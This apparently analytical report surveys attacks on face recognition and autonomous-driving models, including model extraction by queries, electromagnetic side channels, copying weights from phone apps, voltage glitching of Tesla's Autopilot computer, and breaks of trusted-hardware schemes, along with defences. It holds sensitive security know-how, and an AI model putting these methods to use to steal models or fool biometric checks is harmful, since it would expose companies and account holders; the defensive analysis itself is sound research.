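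The researchers tested these faces on open-source systems and on systems built on Amazon Rekognition. The simulated attacker had 5 to 30 attempts, received only a yes or no from the target system, and knew nothing about the victim's face. The attacker spent at most $100 on the service and succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as someone using ordinary photographs of other people.

The absolute risk to one customer is still small. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, thirty attempts with ordinary photographs would succeed about 0.03% of the time, so a 9.5-fold increase would raise the chance to about 0.3%. The tests covered only matching, and a real attacker would also have to get past liveness detection. But someone who could try a thousand accounts might expect to enter about three of them. Secrecy at the bank would not help, because the useful information comes from its supplier.

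A car is much harder to query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists object detection and path planning models among those that researchers have reconstructed through black-box access. With such access, they normally submit images directly and read the model's outputs. The buyer of a complete car has to put objects in front of the camera and watch the dashboard or the steering. If each test takes two minutes, 1,000 queries take about 33 hours and 100,000 take more than four months. The buyer will therefore probably do most of the work on a substitute and use the car to check the result, as researchers who test commercial cars often do.

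### How much access attackers have in practice

Published attacks often assume more access than companies give. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, about one in eleven of them in the car industry or its suppliers. They asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with what 40 papers on model extraction needed:

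| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed more than 1,000 queries, which only about 24% of the practitioners allowed. Outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but did not have the model.

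Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. That criticism is fair for attacks that rely on queries, but the survey offers less reassurance about substitute attacks, which may need no queries. The survey records the access that companies say they give, and a respondent whose product allows no queries may not have considered that an attacker can buy the same model from its supplier. The respondents volunteered in 2023 and came from many industries, so the percentages are only a rough guide to face recognition and driving.

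### Defences that limit what queries reveal

Limiting queries is the obvious defence, but paid services set looser limits than those on login attempts because customers need to make many queries. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. An attacker could make 100,000 queries in about three and a half days on the free tier, or in under three hours on a paid one. The attacker can also split the queries among several accounts.

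A service can also return less information. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on one common type of model. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only the final answer. Removing the probabilities altogether was a much stronger defense. For the small neural networks, the attacker then needed about 108,000 queries on average to reach 99% agreement, about twenty times as many as before. Removing probabilities is worthwhile wherever customers can manage without them, although extraction remains possible.

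*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that alters a classifier's scores to mislead attackers who use them to guide their changes. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest, so honest users still get the same answer. Neither this nor rounding the scores affects an attack prepared entirely on a downloaded substitute.

Researchers disagree about how well a provider can spot extraction while it is happening. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which deals with language models, argues that single queries look harmless but many together form a suspicious pattern. *Caliber* (2026) assumes that a provider cannot reliably tell extraction from heavy legitimate use, because the two overlap in volume and content. Both can be right, since a detector may catch careless attackers and miss those who imitate a normal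 customer. A strict detector will also block some paying customers, which gives the provider a reason to keep it lenient. Monitoring does not help when the model runs inside a phone or car that the attacker owns and keeps offline.

Watermarking helps the owner of a model identify a copy after it has been made. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, in the hope that a copy will inherit them. If a rival's product gives the same unusual answers, the owner has evidence of theft. This may help a company recover its losses in court, but it does not stop anyone from making the copy or using it to prepare attacks. The owner also cannot check for the watermark if a criminal keeps the substitute on his own computer.

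## Reading a model's structure from a chip's electromagnetic signals

Even a system that accepts no queries can reveal something about its model, because a working chip gives off weak radio waves whose strength varies with what it is calculating. Security engineers call this kind of unintended physical effect a side channel, and cryptographers have used side channels to recover secret keys since the 1990s.

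ModelSpy, an attack that KAIST announced in March 2026, recovers a hidden model's architecture from the chip's electromagnetic signals, from several metres away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented it in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security conference that February. Because ModelSpy recovers the architecture but not the weights, it turns a black-box target into a grey-box one.

### How memory traffic shapes a radio signal

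ModelSpy targets graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks. A GPU running a network constantly moves weights and intermediate results in and out of its memory, and each type of layer produces its own pattern of memory traffic. For example, a convolution layer, which slides small filters across an image, uses memory differently from a pooling layer, which only shrinks its input.

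Meanwhile, components such as the memory clock and the voltage regulators switch at a fairly steady rate and emit a radio wave. Memory traffic changes the strength of this wave, much as a voice changes the strength of the wave in AM radio. Xiao and colleagues write the resulting signal as a product:

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$$

The carrier is the steady wave, and the other factor is the network's memory activity at time *t*. They model this activity as a series of steps:

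$$s_{\text{DNN}}(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m \, u(t - t_m)$$

Here *t*ₘ is the moment of the *m*-th memory access, *A*ₘ is its strength, and *u* jumps from 0 to 1 at that moment. A receiver that removes the carrier recovers these steps, as a radio recovers a voice. When the researchers recorded the signal from a 12-layer network, its strength visibly changed as one layer ended and the next began.

GPU makers already vary the clock frequency slightly to avoid interfering with other devices. This spreads the energy over more frequencies, but the pattern remains. Earlier attacks on GPUs used the magnetic field instead, which gives a cleaner signal but weakens so quickly with distance that the sensor had to be within millimetres of the power cable.

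### From the signal to a list of layers

Xiao and colleagues trained a network of their own to interpret the recording, because an attacker cannot compare it with every possible network. Even with five types of layer, a 100-layer network can have 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, different layer sequences. The same layer can also produce different signals, because software can calculate a convolution in several ways.

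This network first processes the whole recording and represents each moment in the context of what comes before and after it, which helps when noise hides part of a layer. It then labels each moment with a layer type, a step called segmentation. Finally, a set of small specialised networks estimates each layer's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of its filters. They make an estimate for every moment within the layer, and the most common estimate is taken as the result.

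Training such a network takes thousands of labelled examples, and labelling radio recordings by hand is slow. The researchers noticed that software on their own GPUs could log memory traffic and the name of the layer running at each moment. These logs resemble the radio signal closely enough for most of the training. They trained the network on logs from 2,300 architectures, then adapted it to real radio noise with recordings from another 260. Starting with the logs raised average segmentation accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%. The victim's computer needs no logging software.

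### Accuracy, distance and unfamiliar hardware

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on five NVIDIA consumer GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, using 260 architectures that were not in the training data. Some were variants of well-known designs and others were random combinations of layers. ModelSpy averaged 97.6% for layer segmentation and 94.0% for hyperparameters, with the receiver normally one metre from the computer.

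The 97.6% is the share of moments labelled correctly, so layers that run longer count for more. The researchers also counted how many layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered list, which averaged 14% of the true number of layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image network, the figure was 20%. With an earlier close-range method, adapted to the same recordings, it was 49%.

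Despite these errors, when the researchers trained four reconstructed networks to classify small photographs, each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. This is a lenient check, however, because quite different architectures can do equally well on such a task.

The researchers used one GPU to measure the effect of distance. Segmentation accuracy fell from 97.1% close to the computer to 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. Hyperparameter accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.7% at five metres. Walls made little difference. Behind wood, concrete or glass, segmentation accuracy stayed at 96% or higher and hyperparameter accuracy at 85.7% or higher. Five metres is enough to reach the next office or the next lane at a traffic light, but the researchers only attacked desktop computers, with no metal car body in the way.

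Unfamiliar hardware reduced accuracy more than walls did. When the researchers trained ModelSpy on one GPU and tested it on another of the same generation, segmentation accuracy averaged 91.6% for the older generation and 85.5% for the newer one. Across generations it averaged 70.5%, and the worst pairing scored 60.3%. Unfamiliar software also reduced accuracy. A version trained only on networks running in PyTorch, a common programming library, scored 66.9% on networks running in TensorFlow, another such library. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%.

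The attack therefore works best when the attacker has a copy of the victim's hardware and can run their own networks on it. A car buyer has the right hardware, but the manufacturer has usually blocked it from running outside software.

The test conditions also favoured ModelSpy. Each victim model processed between 64 and 784 images at once, while a car typically processes one frame from each camera at a time and a face login processes a single face. Each layer normally runs for less time on a smaller batch, and ModelSpy had more trouble with layers that ran briefly, so its accuracy could be much lower when the victim processes a single image.

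ModelSpy can recognise new combinations of layers, but only if the layer types and settings appeared in its training data. It has difficulty recovering unusual choices, such as even-width filters. It may therefore work least well on unconventional in-house designs, which attackers are also least likely to guess.

### What the recovered architecture was worth

Xiao and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps an attacker by using substitute models to attack five image classifiers. They altered 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, public collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They used the one-step gradient method and changed pixels by up to 3% of the brightness range. Four of the classifiers, AlexNet, VGG and two ResNets, use convolutions. The fifth is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

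The table gives the attack success rates, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second:

| Victim | Recovered architecture | Best wrong architecture | "Ensemble" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% / 53% | 17% / 27% | 17% / 27% |
| VGG | 49% / 51% | 40% / 48% | 31% / 39% |
| ResNet-34 | 64% / 74% | 60% / 68% | 42% / 52% |
| ResNet-101 | 56% / 66% | 56% / 63% | 41% / 47% |
| Vision transformer | 59% / 53% | 20% / 38% | 24% / 31% |

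Compared with an ensemble of substitute models, the recovered architecture raised the attack's success rate by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 points on CIFAR-100. That rate was within four points of the rate for a substitute with exactly the right architecture, so ModelSpy's mistakes reduced the attack's success only slightly.

However, the ensemble is a weaker baseline than its name suggests. Attackers normally prepare each image against all the models in an ensemble at once. In all ten cases here, the ensemble's success rate is within one percentage point of the average for the five single substitutes. This looks like the result an attacker could expect from picking one of the five at random.

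The recovered architecture's average advantage over the best wrong architecture is smaller, at about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, and most of it comes from AlexNet and the vision transformer. For the ResNet victims, another ResNet worked nearly as well as the recovered architecture, so an attacker who guessed that the victim was a ResNet would have gained little from spying on the GPU.

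For the vision transformer, the right architecture nearly tripled the success rate on CIFAR-10. But the test included only one transformer, so it cannot show whether a different transformer would have done almost as well. If so, the attacker needs to know only the model's family, and might learn it from a company's publications or by trying one substitute of each kind.

Knowing the architecture could help an attacker more than these figures suggest if it reveals which public model the developer started from. The attacker could then download that model's weights and use them in the kind of shared-backbone attack that Arakelyan and colleagues tested.

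Xiao and colleagues did not attack a face recognition or driving system. Their paper describes a car accelerating when it should stop only as a possible consequence. A real attacker would also need suitable images to train a substitute model, and could not get them from the radio signal.

### Recovering weights with a probe on the chip

Recovering weights takes much closer access. The attacker needs to know the inputs to a calculation, and then tests guesses about the weight against the signal. Suppose the chip multiplies an input by a weight that is either 3 or 5, and the signal gets stronger with the number of ones in the binary result. If the weight is 3, inputs of 3 and 5 give 9 (1001, two ones) and 15 (1111, four ones), so the signal is stronger for the input 5. If the weight is 5, the same inputs give 15 (four ones) and 25 (11001, three ones), so the signal is weaker for the input 5.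 Real signals are so noisy that the attacker has to combine hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) applied this principle in *BarraCUDA* to two NVIDIA Jetson modules, small computers for products such as drones and smart cameras. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe close to the chip. They needed to know the model's architecture beforehand, which an attack like ModelSpy could help reveal, and they used an identical device to learn where the signal leaked.

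Ten days of recording on the older module, the Jetson Nano, yielded 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image network. One day of recording on the newer Jetson Orin Nano yielded 316 parameters from one layer, and neither attempt recovered a whole model.

Once the recordings were ready, extracting each weight from the older module took about six minutes of computing. At that rate, a compact face network with a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, or about four days on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues think they lack the means for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or state could do it. Extraction could be harder on the newer module, where each result from the second layer onwards depended on four weights at once. This raised the number of combinations to test from 256 to about 4.3 billion.

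Members of the same group improved the method in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). They recovered all 288 weights of one layer on an Orin Nano with far fewer recordings. They also pointed an antenna at a desktop GPU running a small language model, from one metre away through glass. They took two million recordings, assumed they knew seven neighbouring weights, and ranked the 5,106 possible values of an eighth. In three tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe exploiting this long-range leak as "not yet practical".

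*Kraken* points out that many developers adapt a public model by changing only a small set of weights, so an attacker who has the public version needs to recover only those.

### Google's Edge TPU, one layer at a time

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University (2025) recovered the architectures of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip used in small devices. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic signal with a probe. They then generated signals on the device for 5,530 possible versions of the first layer, chose the version that matched best, and did the same for each following layer. Ten layers take about 55,000 comparisons this way, while trying every combination would take more than 10³⁷.

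The method took about three hours per layer, or roughly nine days for a 75-layer version of ResNet-50. It recovered an average of 99.91% of the layer details across 18 models and made no errors on 14 of them. That figure excludes how branches of the network connect, which the researchers assumed the attacker would guess correctly. The attacker must also be able to run his own models on the device.

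The university's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, refers to recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy, which goes further than the paper. The paper recovered no weights, so anyone who wanted a working copy would still have to train it.

### How close these chips are to cars and cameras

None of these experiments used a computer from a production car, although some of the hardware is related. The Jetson Orin Nano and three of ModelSpy's five GPUs belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, and NVIDIA sells larger Orin chips to car makers. A larger chip does more work in parallel, and Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking a large GPU would take more resources and might require several probes. Tesla designs its own driving chips, so experiments on NVIDIA hardware are weak evidence about them.

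In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay recovered layer details with more than 95% accuracy from another NVIDIA design, the NVDLA neural network accelerator, which NVIDIA includes in its Jetson Xavier modules. But they tested the accelerator's smallest version on a laboratory board, running LeNet, a tiny network by modern standards.

The link to phones and cameras is more direct. *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Seshadri, 2021) lists Google's Pixel 4, which has face unlock, among the products that use Edge TPUs. However, Kurian and colleagues used a development board, where it was easier to reach the chip and load any model they chose than it would be on a finished phone.

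The same chip can also leak the images it is processing. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed these images from an Edge TPU's emissions, and they note that such devices often handle biometric data. Keeping the model secret would not protect people's images from this attack.

### Shielding, jamming and dummy computations

A metal enclosure is the most promising defence against an eavesdropper at a distance. *Kraken* predicts that metallic shielding will solve the long-range problem on its own. Shielding adds cost and takes up space but barely slows the chip, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026). Manufacturers should test the enclosure against this kind of attack. Meeting the usual limits on radio emissions is not enough, because those limits are meant to prevent interference and ordinary desktop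 computers have to meet them too.

Shielding is much less effective against an attacker who can open the case. NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but a car maker cannot do this when the attacker owns the car.

Jamming drowns out the leaked signals with radio noise. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer cut ModelSpy's segmentation accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%, but at two metres it cut accuracy only to 96.6%. Ordinary office radio traffic therefore gives little protection. A jammer strong enough to help would disrupt Wi-Fi, which uses some of the same frequencies, and many countries ban jammers.

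Dummy computations, such as running a second network on the same chip, mix a false signal with the real one, but they slow the system down. If a car's network needs 30 milliseconds per frame and the dummy work doubles that, a car moving at 50 km/h travels another 40 centimetres before the result is ready. The maker could compensate with a faster chip, but it would be more expensive and use more power. A customer logging in with her face would not notice the delay, so this defence suits face recognition better than driving.

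Other defences protect the weights. Masking combines the numbers in a calculation with random ones and removes the random part at the end, so the signal no longer reveals the true values. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications each time. Both slow the chip, and neither would offer much protection against ModelSpy, because memory traffic would still rise and fall with each layer.

It is hard to say which of these defences are worth using, because Mohammadi and colleagues indicate whether each one increases delay, power use or chip area, but not by how much, and none of the attack papers measures the overhead of the defences it proposes. Shielding is the easiest to justify, since it stops the only attack here that works without touching the device. An attacker who can open the case may not bother with radio signals, because he may be able to copy the model from the device's storage,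 or induce faults in its computer to get past the locks.

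## Copying the model from a phone, a car computer or a company's files

A phone app or car that runs its own model carries a copy of the weights. The company can encrypt the file, but the processor has to multiply the camera data by the real weights, so the device has to decrypt the model before using it. The key must already be on the device or reach it over the network.

Encryption protects a model on a phone less well than it protects a message, because the recipient may also be the thief. The customer controls the phone that decrypts the model. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model theft from devices, describes how such attackers rely on a readable copy eventually appearing in memory, however many times the developer has encrypted the model.

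Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because it lets a computer calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but it takes far too much computation for most phones or for a car that has to brake in time.

### Android apps in 2020

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) conducted the first large study of the problem, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To see which models were encrypted, they measured how random each file looked, since encrypted data looks more random than ordinary weights. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the models had no protection, so anyone could get them by downloading and unpacking the app. Protection was rarest on Google Play, where only 26% of the apps that ran models on the phone encrypted them.

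The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models by running the apps on their own phones and searching the memory for a decrypted copy. They selected 82 apps, got the model to run in 29 and recovered it from 18. The paper describes this as 66% of the apps that use protection, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and that leaves out the 53 apps in which the model never ran. Some of those apps required a local phone number or bank account, which would not stop an attacker who lives in the right country. The researchers deliberately used a simple method, so the 11 models they missed were not necessarily well protected.

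One lending app encrypted its models for reading identity cards and checking that a live person is present, packed them into an archive, and encrypted the archive too. Researchers still found readable models in the phone's memory. Extra layers of encryption make the stored file harder to read, but the app has to remove them all to run the model.

Of the 15 recovered models that the paper describes individually, ten process faces, and two of those are liveness detectors. The paper lists none of the 15 as a face matcher, although it names face recognition among the uses of the recovered models. A liveness detector may be more useful to an impostor than a matcher, because a photograph of the victim can already pass the matcher.

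The 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps, with the same protection in each. One liveness model from SenseTime, a Chinese supplier of face recognition software, was in 81 apps. A bank that buys such a model depends on the security of every other company that ships it.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Two of them said they had no practical way to protect their models.

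### What later studies of phones found

Some large companies still leave models unencrypted. In November 2024 Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that checks pictures for nudity so that the Google Messages app can blur them. It runs on the phone, which keeps the pictures private. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, who work for the French AI security company Skyld AI, found the model in an ordinary file on a Pixel 6 (*Breaking SafetyCore*, 2025). They used its weights to calculate small changes to pictures that made the filter miss explicit content, a white-box attack that secrecy is supposed to prevent.

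Google had stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, a common way to make a model smaller and faster. The usual gradient calculation does not work on such numbers, but the file also contains what an attacker needs to convert them back:

$$w \approx s \cdot (w_q - z)$$

Here *w* is the original weight, *w_q* is the stored whole number, *s* is a scale and *z* is an offset. Suppose the scale is 0.02, the offset is 5 and the original weight is 0.537. Dividing the weight by the scale and adding the offset gives 31.85, which the developer's software rounds to 32. The attacker calculates 0.02 × (32 − 5) and gets 0.54, an error of 0.003. Guyomard and colleagues found no significant difference between their converted model and the original.

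Apple's devices also contain many readable models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems for phones, tablets, computers and televisions, and classed 368 as holding readable weights. A stricter test would lower that count somewhat, but the researchers recognised no encryption in any format that stored the weights. The models do tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging, so Apple may see little reason to hide them. The researchers reported three other problems to Apple, including a model that crashes when loaded, and Apple replied that none crossed a security boundary. Those reports did not cover the readable weights.

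Owners of a device may also be able to change a model. On a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, Agyemang and colleagues altered 16 bytes of a model that helps choose which suggestions to show. The model's output changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the software they examined never checked whether the weights were genuine. Apple seals the part of the storage that holds these models, and restarting the device restored the original behaviour. An ordinary app does not have that protection against a determined owner. If a bank's server accepts the result of a liveness check run on the customer's phone, an impostor using his own phone may be able to replace the liveness model instead of fooling it.

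Some developers try to hide the model by converting it into machine code, which leaves no separate model file to find. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, used a language model to help interpret such code and watched the program's memory as it ran. They rebuilt nearly identical models from 88 test programs. For another eight, which used reduced-precision weights, the rebuilt models averaged 72% accuracy. All 96 programs contained common research models, so models in commercial apps with extra protection could be harder to copy.

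Obfuscation, which scrambles a model's structure or weights, has had partial success. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI on phones, that the obfuscation tool DynaMO cut the share of weights an attack could extract, from about 99% to 53%, while using 28% more memory. The scrambled model still has to give the right answers, so an attacker who watches it run can learn how its parts connect.

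It is hard to say how often model theft succeeds on today's commercial apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, cites a tool called DeMistify that reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%. But Nayan and colleagues tested published tools on real models and found that the tools may perform worse than their papers report. *THEMIS* (2025) adds watermarks to models already in apps, which requires extracting the models first. It failed on some encrypted apps because it did not recognise their decryption functions, and some of the models it extracted lacked the information needed to use them.

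Huang and colleagues conclude that model theft is "far from trivial", mainly because developers write their own encryption and model formats. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the app works, which is the weakness Kerckhoffs warned about. It is good at stopping tools that process thousands of apps automatically, but less effective against someone who can spend weeks studying one bank's app to break into that bank.

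An attacker may not need to extract the whole model, or any of it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public models that app developers had built their own models from, and used those public models to fool 38 of 53 Android apps. Encrypting the apps' files would not have prevented the attack.

Huang and colleagues also point out that stealing a model does not let the thief control what somebody else's phone camera captures. This is more reassuring for a filter on a victim's phone than for a bank login, because an impostor can log in from his own phone and choose what to show its camera.

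### What trusted hardware protects, and what it costs

Trusted hardware is a protected part of a chip that is meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's owner. If the phone decrypts and runs the model only there, an attacker who searches the ordinary memory finds nothing useful.

Running a model in trusted hardware can slow it down. The protected area usually belongs to the main processor, which multiplies large tables of numbers much more slowly than a graphics chip does (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, 2026), and moving data in and out of protected memory takes extra time. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with their own models already used the graphics chip, so those models could become noticeably slower if moved.

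Newer designs let the protected area use the phone's AI accelerator directly. Huang and colleagues report that one of these, TZ-LLM, makes a language model take 5% to 28% longer to produce its first word and slows the rest of its output by less than 5%. This slowdown is small, and a compact face network is much smaller than a language model, so running a whole face matcher in trusted hardware looks realistic. But according to the same survey, phones still lack a widely adopted system that runs ordinary models in trusted hardware without special work by the developer.

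Other designs keep only a few secrets in the protected area and let the fast chip work with disguised weights. For example, suppose the real weight is 3 and the secret is 7. The fast chip receives 3 × 7 = 21 and multiplies it by an input of 2, which gives 42. The protected area then divides by 7 to get the right answer, 6. Real schemes use more complicated disguises that shuffle the weights, mix them together or add random numbers.

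*Amulet* (2025) presents a design of this kind that makes the model take up to 4.8 times as long to run as it would without protection. That delay could be acceptable for a face login. But a car travelling at 50 km/h, with a network that normally takes 30 milliseconds per frame, would go up to 1.6 metres further before the result was ready.

*Amulet* includes a proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Several other schemes have failed. For example, multiplying a whole row of weights by a secret number does not change the row's direction. The rows (3, 4) and (21, 28) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered private weights by comparing the directions of the disguised weights with those of the public model the developer had started from. Its inventors then proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. Huang and colleagues'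 survey of July 2026 lists ArrowCloak among the available defences. In August, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke it by exploiting low-rank structure, where a large table of numbers can be built from a few underlying patterns.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes another failure. The attacked system saved time by reusing a fixed set of random numbers prepared in advance. This let an attacker cancel out the disguise one layer at a time and recover all the weights. Both broken schemes protected language models, so they are only indirect evidence about face recognition and autonomous driving systems. But they show how a shortcut taken for speed can undo the protection, and a car maker would be under strong pressure to take such shortcuts.

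Running the whole model in the protected area avoids these attacks but is not completely safe. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered neural network weights from SGX, Intel's trusted hardware for ordinary processors. SGX hides the contents of protected memory, but an attacker who controls the rest of the computer can very precisely control how the protected program runs and learn about the weights from its behaviour.

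### How Tesla protects its weights, and how researchers reached the key

Tesla protects the weights in its cars much more thoroughly than most phone apps protect theirs. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, studied Hardware 4, the version of the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023.

The car downloads the encrypted weights and asks Tesla's servers for the key to decrypt them. Tesla encrypts this key so that only the chip in that car's computer can recover it. A separate processor on the chip checks that the message came from Tesla and decrypts the key. The chip then re-encrypts the key with its own secret and stores it. When the car needs the model, the chip decrypts the weights inside memory reserved for its neural network processor, and the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

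This removes the weakness that Sun and colleagues exploited in phones, because an attacker who searches the computer's ordinary memory will not find the model. The remaining weakness is that the key briefly exists in readable form in the memory of the processor that recovers it.

The TU Berlin researchers got at the key by attacking the computer's startup process. The chip normally runs only software digitally signed by Tesla. A very short drop in the chip's supply voltage can cause an error in a calculation, and if the error comes at the right moment, the chip accepts software it should have rejected. The researchers could then run their own programs with access to the processors that handle the keys. Their attack succeeded 292 times in 60,083 automated attempts, or about once in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so the attack worked about every six seconds. They measured this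 on a single chip, and others may behave differently.

Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight encryption key among the secrets this attack can extract, along with the key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's software "and especially weights", though they do not present a decrypted model.

The chip's root keys, from which it derives other keys, "seem to be safe". Tesla keeps them in key slots, storage that the encryption hardware can use but software cannot read. Even someone who takes over the processor can make the hardware use a root key but cannot copy it. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend that designers use such slots wherever they can. If Tesla kept the weight key in a slot, the attack would be less useful, although an intruder might still be able to make the hardware decrypt the weights.

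The researchers do not say whether Tesla uses the same weight key for many cars. If it does, a key taken from one car's computer would decrypt the model for all of those cars. Even if each car has its own key, the decrypted model would probably be the same for every car in a series.

The attack requires physical possession of an Autopilot computer, but a thief who only wants the model doesn't need a victim's car. When the TU Berlin group attacked the previous version, Hardware 3, they bought the circuit board from a local scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*.

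Tesla has had time to respond to this type of attack. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used a voltage drop to bypass all the start-up protection of an Nvidia chip found in earlier Autopilot computers, and extracted decryption keys. The attack on Hardware 3 followed in 2023. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that nearly the same attack worked on Hardware 4, although they had to remove more components from the board, and that Tesla had added no new defences against it.

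They nevertheless think that outsiders will soon lose the chance to analyse the system, and they regard this as a loss. Access to the computer lets independent researchers look for privacy violations, investigate crashes and test how easily the models can be fooled. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), which announced the group's talk on Hardware 3, similarly complains that the security protecting Tesla's models from competitors also keeps crash investigators from getting camera recordings. Greentheonly, who recovered the missing data in the Benavides case, helped the group obtain hardware.

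Crash investigators could do their work using only the recordings, but researchers testing the models for weaknesses need the same access an attacker wants.

### What insiders and careless companies have leaked

None of this encryption protects the copies a company keeps for its own work. Engineers need readable weights to train and test a model, so an employee with the right access can copy them without extracting them from a car or a phone.

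The best-known theft in automated driving involved Anthony Levandowski, an early leader of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. As he prepared to leave, he downloaded thousands of confidential files to his own laptop. Gizmodo puts the number at 14,000, and CFO, a business news site, says they included development schedules and product designs. Levandowski then founded Otto, a self-driving company that Uber bought in 2016 for more than $600 million.

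Waymo sued Uber, claiming that Uber's laser sensors used Waymo's designs. The companies settled in February 2018, and Waymo's parent company received Uber shares worth $245 million. Uber maintained throughout that Waymo's secrets had never reached its servers or been part of its development work.

Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned an internal document that tracked the project's progress, CNN reported. In August 2020 Judge William Alsup, who called his offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", sentenced him to 18 months in prison. He also had to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

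These accounts do not mention model weights, and the lawsuit was mainly about sensors. The case is good evidence that one employee could remove a large amount of secret material, but it does not show that anyone has taken a driving model from a company this way. Stealing a model would involve taking far less. A compact face network fits in a four-megabyte file, about the size of a phone photo, and would be much less conspicuous than 14,000 documents.

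In face recognition, the best-documented leak came from Clearview AI, an American company that lets police search for a face among billions of pictures collected from the internet. In April 2020 the security firm SpiderSilk found that outsiders could access a store of Clearview's internal files. The store required a password, but a mistake in its settings let anyone register as a new user. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* reports that the files included source code, secret keys and the credentials for Clearview's cloud storage. That storage held finished and unfinished versions of its apps. TechSpot's *Clearview AI's cybersecurity in question after researchers discover unsecured repository* reports that these included working versions for Windows, macOS, iPhones and Android.

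Neither report mentions weights, though some may have been exposed. Source code alone can help an attacker build a better substitute model, because it may reveal the architecture, how the software aligns faces, or the decision threshold. Leaked credentials can be worse because they may give access to storage that was not part of the original leak, but a company can replace them much faster than it can replace a model.

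## Deceiving a face recognition system

An attacker who has a copy of a face matcher, or a good substitute for it, can calculate how to change his appearance so that the matcher misidentifies him. He can also show the camera a false face, feed false video to the software behind the camera, or replace the stored template. These other attacks often require no knowledge of the matcher.

### Moving the similarity score

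In an impersonation attack, the attacker makes the system accept him as a particular other person. In an avoidance attack, which researchers also call dodging, he keeps it from recognising him. If *x'* is the embedding of his altered face and τ is the decision threshold, the two goals are:

$$\text{impersonation: } S(x', y_{\text{target}}) \geq \tau \qquad\qquad \text{avoidance: } S(x', y_{\text{own}}) < \tau$$

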